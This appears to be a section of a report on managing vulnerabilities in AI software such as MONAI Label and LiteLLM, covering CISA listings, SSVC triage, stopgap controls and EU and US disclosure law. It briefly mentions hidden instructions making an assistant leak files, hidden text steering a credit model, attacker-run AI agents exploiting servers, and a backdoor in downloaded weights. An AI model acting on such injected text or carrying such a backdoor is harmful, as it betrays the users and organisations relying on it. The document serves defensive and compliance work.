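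Matching the advisory to installed software may have taken operators longer than any of these steps. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) points out that research groups often start the server with a single command on their own workstation, outside central IT's patching routine. Reed asks who at a university is responsible for such software, but doesn't claim to know. Nobody seems to have published how long operators took to find their affected installations.

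### AI tools in CISA's catalogue

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities can help with the decision. In 2026, CISA added vulnerabilities in at least three AI tools, starting with the browser vulnerability in Ray on 17 August, followed by LiteLLM, and then MONAI Label on 23 November. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported the LiteLLM addition on 4 September.

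Two other products in that group can also affect AI systems. Starlette is a Python web framework that vLLM and many other AI servers depend on, and Kestra schedules automated work. An operator who searched the catalogue only for products sold as AI would miss both.

The catalogue gives little detail about the attacks. For MONAI Label, other sources describe files planted on a university server and a takeover. The LiteLLM listing is evidence of attacks but gives no motive. LiteLLM passes requests to many companies' models and usually holds the access keys for those services, so an operator with an exposed copy should replace the keys as well as install the update.

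A tool's absence from the catalogue doesn't mean it is safe. CISA didn't list MONAI Label until 76 days after the attacks began. The listing also conflicted with CISA's own assessment in the CVE record, where Reed found exploitation still marked as "none". The record's description does mention attacks since September, but software that read only CISA's assessment would have treated the vulnerability as unexploited.

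### Choosing how fast to act

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for turning facts like these into a decision. It replaces a severity score with a few questions whose answers lead through a decision tree. The version for deploying organisations has four questions and four possible outcomes:

- defer, which means taking no action for now
- scheduled, which means acting at the next regular maintenance
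- out-of-cycle, which means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary
- immediate, which means acting at once, even if normal work has to stop

Suppose a hospital runs MONAI Label 0.8.5 on 23 November. Its doctors use the outlines to help plan radiotherapy, so altering them could affect where a patient receives radiation. In the first version, a partner hospital connects to the server over the internet and nobody has turned on the login. In the second, only two workstations in the imaging department can reach the server, and neither can reach the internet.

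| Question | Possible answers | Reachable from the internet | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting it? | None known; public demonstration; active attacks | Active | Active |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open | Open | Small |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the human impact? | Low; medium; high; very high | High | High |
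| **Outcome** | | **Immediate** | **Out-of-cycle** |

The third question covers every step from finding a target to exploiting it. Attackers can automate those steps against MONAI Label, because it requires no login by default and AI agents have already carried out most of them. The fourth question combines harm to people's safety with damage to the organisation's essential work.

The CVSS score is 9.8 in both versions, so a hospital that sorted by severity would treat them the same. Under SSVC, the exposed hospital should disconnect the server that day and tell its partner why. The isolated hospital can finish the morning's scans, then upgrade that evening or the next day. If the outlines were only for research, the human impact would be lower and the isolated server could probably wait for regular maintenance.

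The answers can also be wrong. If the hospital copied "none" from CISA's assessment in the CVE record, it would get less urgent outcomes. It also needs to check whether "isolated" is still accurate, because someone might have connected one of the two workstations to the internet after the network diagram was drawn. And if the hospital thinks of MONAI Label as only a research tool, it may rate the human impact low without asking what the doctors do with the outlines.

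US federal agencies now have to use a similar method. BOD 26-04, a directive CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, requires them to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them put off others. ExecutiveGov lists its four criteria as public exposure, presence in CISA's catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate exploitation, and how much control they would gain. The last criterion replaces SSVC's question about human impact. Control is easier to judge from a CVE record, but the record doesn't include local facts such as whether a hospital's doctors rely on the server for radiotherapy.

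The deadlines are three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade (陳, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, 2026). The three-day deadline includes weekends and applies, for example, to a publicly exposed system, like the first hospital's, with a vulnerability that is in the catalogue and that attackers can exploit automatically. Previously, most deadlines for vulnerabilities in the catalogue were 14 to 21 days.

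The directive would bind a hospital only if it were federal, although AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the same practice. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA issued the directive partly because AI is increasing the number of vulnerabilities and reducing the time available to fix them. Patching LMDeploy within three days would still have been too slow.

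### What to do without a patch

An organisation can use SSVC to decide how soon to act, whether or not a patch exists. Between 18 and 22 November, when no fixed version of MONAI Label was available, the exposed hospital would have got the same outcome, "immediate". It would have needed either a compensating control (a measure that reduces exposure without repairing the vulnerability) or a more drastic option.

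The table compares six options. The review dates are suggestions for a vulnerability as serious as this one, and an organisation could reasonably choose others.

| Option | Cost | Limit | Proof of completion | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove network access | Remote users lose the system | Attackers can still come through a machine that has access | Connection attempts from every blocked network fail | After two weeks, and after any network change |
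| Disable a feature | Staff lose the feature and anything that depends on it | The same mistake may exist elsewhere in the program | A test copy with the same settings refuses the attack | Weekly, and after every restart or update |
| Reduce an agent's permissions | People have to do some tasks themselves | The attacker can misuse whatever permissions remain | The agent attempts the forbidden action and outside software blocks it | Monthly, and whenever someone adds a tool |
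| Repair a private fork | Engineers' time, now and at every update | The repair may be incomplete | The attack fails, normal work succeeds, and every server runs the repaired build | At every release of the original project |
| Replace the component | Testing, moving data and retraining staff | The replacement has vulnerabilities of its own | A search finds no copy of the old component | After a month, in case an old copy has returned |
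| Switch the system off | All the work it did stops | This doesn't undo an earlier break-in | The system doesn't answer, and stays off after the machine restarts | Every few days, because people are waiting for it |

Removing network access is usually the quickest response. The Hacker News recommends firewall and routing rules for MONAI Label, since a hard-to-guess web address would not keep attackers out. But blocking access from the internet does not protect a server from attackers already inside its network. After taking over the first university's server, the attackers gave their agents a tunnel into a second university's network, where the same software was running.

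Turning on MONAI Label's login is a sensible addition, but it would only keep out people who don't have a password. According to Suriq, anyone with an annotator's account, the ordinary role for people who draw outlines, could still exploit the vulnerability. An attacker with a stolen password could do the same.

Disabling the vulnerable feature would be harder. The program saves labels and images in the same unsafe way, so the hospital would have to block both. Its doctors could then look at scans and draw on them but not save the result. SGLang operators, by contrast, could turn off unsafe messages between components and keep the server running, if their setup didn't depend on those messages.

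The maintainers also advised running MONAI Label from an account with few privileges, which is like reducing an agent's permissions. An attacker could still write files wherever that account can, but would have a harder time taking over the whole machine. Restricting the account takes little effort, and the hospital should do it even after installing the fix.

The fix became public on 19 October, and from then on a hospital with its own programmers could have repaired a fork if it had known what the change was for. The advisory made this practical a month later. But version 0.8.6 also fixed a second flaw that allowed files to be written outside the permitted folders, this one in how the program unpacked uploaded archives. A programmer who copied only the change mentioned in the advisory might have missed the second fix. The insurer would face the same risk if it copied a single vLLM fix into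 its own fork.

Replacing the software rarely helps in the first few days, because a hospital has to test a new medical tool before doctors can rely on it. Replacement makes more sense when a project no longer has a maintainer but a fork or rival does. Switching the software off is the surest option and is sometimes required. In its entry for MONAI Label, CISA tells agencies to stop using the product if no fix or mitigation exists, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Labelling for research can usually wait a week, but radiotherapy planning may not be able to, so the hospital would need another way to produce the outlines before switching the tool off.

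### Proof, and a date to look again

A ticket marked "done" shows only that somebody believed the work was finished. The best proof is the result of trying to do what should now be impossible, recorded with the date, the machine and the tester's name. For a firewall rule, that means trying to connect from the internet and from the ordinary staff network. For a change to the model, a few failed attacks prove very little, so the organisation should rely on a limit outside the model where it can.

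The proof should cover every copy in the inventory. If the hospital has four servers and tests only three, it should record the job as three-quarters finished.

When attackers had time to exploit a vulnerability before it was patched, the organisation also has to look for signs of a break-in. Installing MONAI Label 0.8.6 fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove any file that an attacker planted in September, including one that runs whenever Python starts. CISA requires federal agencies to follow its rules for forensic triage, a first search for evidence of a break-in. Networks Asia suggests looking for unexpected files outside the storage folder. The hospital should also check for new login keys and scheduled tasks, since an attacker could have used the vulnerability to add either. It should copy the disk before reinstalling anything, because reinstalling may destroy evidence.

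Reed recommends automating steps that are easy to reverse, such as cutting a machine off from the network, and leaving irreversible ones to a person. This would have helped with LMDeploy. If a program could isolate an affected server within minutes of an advisory, the people responsible could decide on the repair the next morning. The program would also isolate some servers because of false advisories like the SQLite ones, so the hospital would have to exempt any system whose sudden loss could hurt a patient.

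Every temporary measure needs a review date because the facts change and people forget. MONAI Label needed a second update three days after the first, so a hospital that installed version 0.8.6 on 22 November and closed the ticket would have been running a server with two known critical vulnerabilities by the 25th. A new release, a report of attacks or a change to the system should bring the review forward. If there is still no fix by the review date, the manager who accepted the risk should have to renew the decision by name. Otherwise a firewall rule meant to last a fortnight can remain the only protection for years, until someone removes it without knowing what it was for.

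### Is slow repair the main problem?

Münch wrote about Flowise in response to a paper in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argued that the disclosure process doesn't work for AI agents. He thinks the Alliance mistook a symptom for the underlying problem. He points out that Flowise, LangFlow, EchoLeak and a vulnerability in the MCP Inspector tool all had patches, and concludes that organisations mainly need to fix known vulnerabilities faster.

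The Flowise case supports him well. The warning was public, the fix was available, and many operators apparently did nothing for seven months. Broader figures also support him. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, down from 38% the year before, as Tenable notes. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Heaton. These figures cover all kinds of software. The catalogue has also generally included only vulnerabilities with a known remedy, so the figures can't show how often operators have none to apply.

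EchoLeak is a poor example for his argument because Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so faster patching by customers would have made no difference. Better disclosure, though, might have helped customers check whether anyone had taken their data.

When Münch says that every case had a patch, he also leaves out Anthropic's archived SQLite server, which he mentions in his summary of the paper. That server had no official patch and no planned one. The vulnerable Postgres server had a repair that never reached the package people installed, and SGLang's operators repeatedly received warnings before there was a fix. Operators could not have solved these problems by updating faster, because there was no fixed version to install.

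Most of MONAI Label's history is evidence against his argument, because the attackers knew about the vulnerability for more than two months before operators did. He cites an estimate that attackers used about 29% of the exploited vulnerabilities recorded in 2025 on or before the day their CVE record appeared. Faster patching can shorten the danger from those vulnerabilities but can't prevent the first attacks. After 22 November, MONAI Label became more like Flowise, because it had a fix that operators had to find out about and install.

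The LMDeploy case supports part of his argument, because it shows that taking weeks to respond is too slow. But if attacks begin within hours, even a very good team will sometimes patch too late. Keeping the server off the internet beforehand would probably help more than patching a day sooner.

Münch wants organisations to judge themselves by their average time to fix a vulnerability. That is worth measuring, but the time is usually counted from when the vulnerability becomes public. A hospital that installed MONAI Label 0.8.6 on the day of its release would have recorded a response time of four days if counted from the advisory, or zero if counted from the release, although its server had been open to attack since at least September. An organisation whose suppliers never disclosed any vulnerabilities would record no delays at all.

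His claim holds for products with an active maintainer and a published fix, but not for AI tools in general. An organisation can find out which problem it mostly has by counting how many of its open vulnerabilities have a fix it could install today. If most do, it should speed up its own decisions and updates. If most don't, it would do better to spend the money on isolating the systems that have no fix and replacing the suppliers that don't answer.

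## What the law requires of vendors and deploying organisations

In many countries, a vendor can ignore a vulnerability report without breaking any law. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) changes this for most software supplied in the EU. It covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, if somebody supplies it in the EU as part of a business, even if the product is free or the supplier is based elsewhere. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which is the person or company that markets the product under its own name, usually the vendor. Medical devices and cars have separate rules.

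Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The duty to fix vulnerabilities and run a disclosure process starts on 11 December 2027, so until then a manufacturer may have to report an exploited vulnerability that the CRA does not yet require it to fix. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed both dates in July 2026 and announced non-binding guidance on how to apply the law.

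### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count. The manufacturer also has to report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
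|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning about it | Within 24 hours of learning about it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning about it | Within 72 hours of learning about it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

If a manufacturer never produces a fix or mitigation, its final report on the vulnerability never falls due, although the authorities can ask for an interim report.

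The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that these duties also cover products already on the market. But Fermigier (2026) explains in *Cyber Resilience Act* that a manufacturer has to report an exploited vulnerability in a library only if its product contains the vulnerable code and can reach it. For example, a vendor that had removed the image-reading part of vLLM from its product wouldn't have to report attacks on that part.

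Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a website that ENISA runs. Fermigier found that manufacturers had to type each report into about 20 text fields and couldn't attach files. The national team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but can delay this if spreading the information would be dangerous.

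Besides filing these reports, which are not public advisories, the manufacturer must tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team can warn them instead. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for this warning, but the duty applies even before a fix exists. MONAI Label's maintainers published their advisory more than two months after attacks began. A commercial manufacturer in that position would have had to warn affected users after it learned of the attacks.

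### Handling vulnerabilities from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer will need a policy on coordinated disclosure, a contact address for reports and a software bill of materials (SBOM). It must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and normally provide security updates for free. Products must also have a secure default configuration, so a commercial product that left authentication off by default, as Ray did for years, would be hard to defend. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

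Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, the products affected, the impact, the severity and how to fix it. These details make up much of a good advisory, though the manufacturer doesn't have to include a CVE ID. The requirement also doesn't cover vulnerabilities that have no fix. Unless attackers are exploiting such a vulnerability, the manufacturer doesn't have to disclose it, and operators will still depend on a coordinator such as CERT/CC to publish it.

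The SBOM only has to list top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product uses directly. A library inside one of those components may not appear.

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. It must tell buyers at the time of purchase the month and year when support ends. It must also keep each security update available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later. If these rules had covered the npm package for Anthropic's Postgres server, Anthropic would have had to release its finished fix during the support period.

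Five years is a long time for an AI product, but a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions can limit its fixes to the latest one if users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs to adjust their hardware and software. This works well for a text editor. It is less clear how the rule applies to a new model that gives different answers, because the customer may have to spend weeks testing it on real claims, and the rule doesn't mention testing.

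### Model weights and hosted models

The CRA defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". Its definitions don't mention model weights, so a regulator could treat them as either code or data. The decision matters most for a company that publishes weights without accompanying code.

Weights inside a larger product are easier to classify. The manufacturer's duties cover the whole product, and a vulnerability can be any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in it that an attacker can exploit. If hidden instructions make an assistant leak a customer's files, that is probably a vulnerability, whether the cause is the assistant's code or its model. The manufacturer could respond with a filter or narrower permissions, since the CRA doesn't require it to change the weights.

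Many publishers of downloadable weights may also fall outside the CRA because they don't supply the weights commercially. A university that gives away a model is unlikely to be acting commercially. A company that gives one away to attract customers to its paid hosting is a harder case, because intending to make money from other services can count as commercial activity. The company may also have trouble claiming the concessions for open-source software, which require openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

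Whether the CRA covers a hosted model depends on what the customer receives. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access. The CRA therefore doesn't cover a chatbot on a website. If a company sells a phone app that needs the company's own hosted model to work, the CRA covers the model's remote processing as part of the app. It doesn't cover a model that another company designed and hosts on its own responsibility, even if the app can't work without it.

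Cloud services instead fall under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires covered organisations to manage security risks, including by handling vulnerabilities, and to report significant incidents. It applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers, generally those with 50 or more employees or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. A small company that offers an AI assistant only through a website can therefore fall outside both laws. This gap may be sizeable, since many of the AI suppliers in Black Kite's study were very small. Data protection law would still apply if the assistant leaked personal data.

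### Open-source projects

An individual who maintains open-source software without making money from it has no obligations under the CRA. ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a draft guide from a working group of open-source organisations, applies the same rule to individuals who receive some money but don't aim to make a profit. Donations that cover a project's costs don't make the project commercial. Contributors aren't responsible for other people's projects, and hosting a package on a site such as PyPI doesn't by itself count as supplying it.

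The CRA gives open-source software stewards lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It must have a documented security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities effectively, and must cooperate with regulators. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. Stewards don't have to meet the support period that applies to manufacturers, and regulators can't fine them for any breach of the CRA.

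These duties come from an article that doesn't apply until December 2027, so stewards don't appear to have any reporting duty yet. This is consistent with ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which describes stewards as using the platform "once applicable".

Many AI companies sell one edition of a product and give away another. Fermigier shows that the law's language versions treat these companies differently. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which suggests that a company can't be both. The French text excludes only the manufacturer of the supported product. The Commission's guidance is more permissive than either text, and a company can be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free one under it. But the guidance isn't binding, and the Commission could revise it.

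In June, the Open Source Security Foundation warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the Cyber Resilience Act and unaware of its deadline (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). Many of them may have no obligations under it, but they would have to understand the rules to know that.

The CRA is meant to help unpaid maintainers by putting the work on companies that use their code. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it writes. This could have helped SGLang's maintainers with their many unsafe uses of pickle. But they would still have to review and merge each contribution, and nobody has settled who should pay for that time.

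### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems separate duties for cybersecurity and for serious incidents. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance. The insurer's assistant for car claims is probably not high-risk.

The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour or output by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A provider that learns of such a vulnerability has to deal with it even if nobody has attacked the system.

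The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only after a serious incident. An incident is serious if a fault in the system has directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report, but only 10 days after a death and 2 days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

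Suppose a tester finds that hidden text in a loan application can make a bank's credit model approve the loan, but nobody has exploited this. The bank has to fix the weakness under Article 15, but it has no serious incident to report. If the model rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank would probably have to report it, even without an attacker. Under the CRA, a manufacturer has to report an exploited vulnerability whether or not it caused serious harm.

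Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. On that timetable, neither duty applies to a bank's credit model yet. Companies planning around the later dates should check them against the current official text.

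Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have duties of this kind, which began in August 2025. They must protect the model and its infrastructure against attack and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to these duties, and developers that sign its safety chapter promise to submit an initial report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

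A manufacturer whose high-risk AI system is also a product under the CRA can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty if it meets the CRA's requirements and documents this. It still has to report serious incidents separately. The Commission may later publish guidance on the CRA's overlap with the AI Act and with the EU's rules for banks, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

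### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires a private software company to accept vulnerability reports, fix the reported flaws or publish advisories. Makers of internet-connected medical devices are an exception. When they apply to sell a new device, they must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM and a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure.

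The strictest general rules, including the patching deadlines in CISA's BOD 26-04, apply to federal civilian agencies but not to private companies or to military and intelligence systems. An agency can pass some of these duties to a supplier by contract, but the directive doesn't require the supplier to produce a patch.

An earlier directive, BOD 20-01 of 2020, requires each civilian agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that covers all its internet-accessible systems. The policy must explain which tests people may run and how to send a report, and promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Someone who found that an agency's public chatbot leaked personal records would therefore have somewhere to report it. The directive is about security, so an agency could still reject a report that the chatbot gives harmful advice.

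Most other arrangements are voluntary, including CISA's SBOM guidance and private companies' disclosure policies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, through which operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another about threats to AI systems. It is unclear whether the centre has begun work. It could help organisations notice problems sooner, but the plan doesn't oblige any company to join, share what it knows or fix a vulnerability, and the centre couldn't make an absent maintainer write a patch.

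### Three invented suppliers

Suppose a Belgian company with 30 employees sells an AI assistant for office work. Customers install a desktop program that contains a small model and open-source serving software, and the program sends harder questions to a large model that another company hosts.

The Belgian company is a manufacturer under the CRA. If attackers exploit a vulnerability in the program today, the company must report this within 24 hours and warn affected users. Regulators can't fine a company this small for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can fine it for missing the later reporting deadlines. From December 2027, it must also handle vulnerabilities in everything it ships, including the serving software, even if the original maintainers don't respond. These handling rules don't apply to versions it put on the market before then, unless it substantially modifies those versions.

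A company that sells a desktop office assistant built on another company's large hosted model doesn't have to repair the model, because the other company is responsible for it. An ordinary office assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so a report that it gives false or offensive answers probably doesn't trigger reporting duties under either the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). If the company replaced the desktop program with a website, the assistant could fall outside the CRA, and the company could be too small for NIS2 to apply. Its customers would then have fewer legal protections for much the same assistant.

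Three volunteers develop the serving software and accept enough donations to pay for their test servers. None of the EU or US rules described here require them to answer reports, write patches or publish advisories, though they can report a vulnerability to a national response team. A foundation that took on lasting responsibility for the project could become a steward. If the volunteers began selling an edition for profit, they would become its manufacturers.

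The Belgian company has to fix its own copy of the software, which gives its customers some protection. An organisation that downloads the software directly from the volunteers gets no such protection, because neither they nor the company has to warn it, and the company's duty to share a fix covers only the maintainers.

The third supplier is a German bank that has fine-tuned a downloaded model to assess loan applications. The bank doesn't supply the model to anyone, so it isn't a manufacturer under the CRA, however much it changes the weights. If it offered customers a phone app that used the model to answer loan questions, it would be a manufacturer, because it would be supplying the app as a product. The model would probably be part of the app's remote processing.

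The AI Act covers in-house systems. A bank that develops a high-risk credit model and uses it under its own name is the provider, so the bank will have to secure the model and report serious incidents once those duties apply.

The bank also has to follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. DORA requires an inventory of computer systems, vulnerability management, and reports to regulators about major incidents. More detailed rules require automated vulnerability scans at least weekly for systems that support critical functions, and monitoring of the open-source libraries those systems use. These requirements cover much of the work of matching advisories to machines, but a scan for known software vulnerabilities won't find a weakness the bank introduced by fine-tuning.

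If the bank discovers a backdoor in the downloaded model and removes it before anyone exploits it, it may not have to tell anyone outside the bank. From December 2027, the CRA will require a manufacturer that finds the same problem in a component of its product to inform whoever maintains that component. The CRA doesn't place this duty on the bank, so other organisations that downloaded the same weights might never hear about the backdoor.
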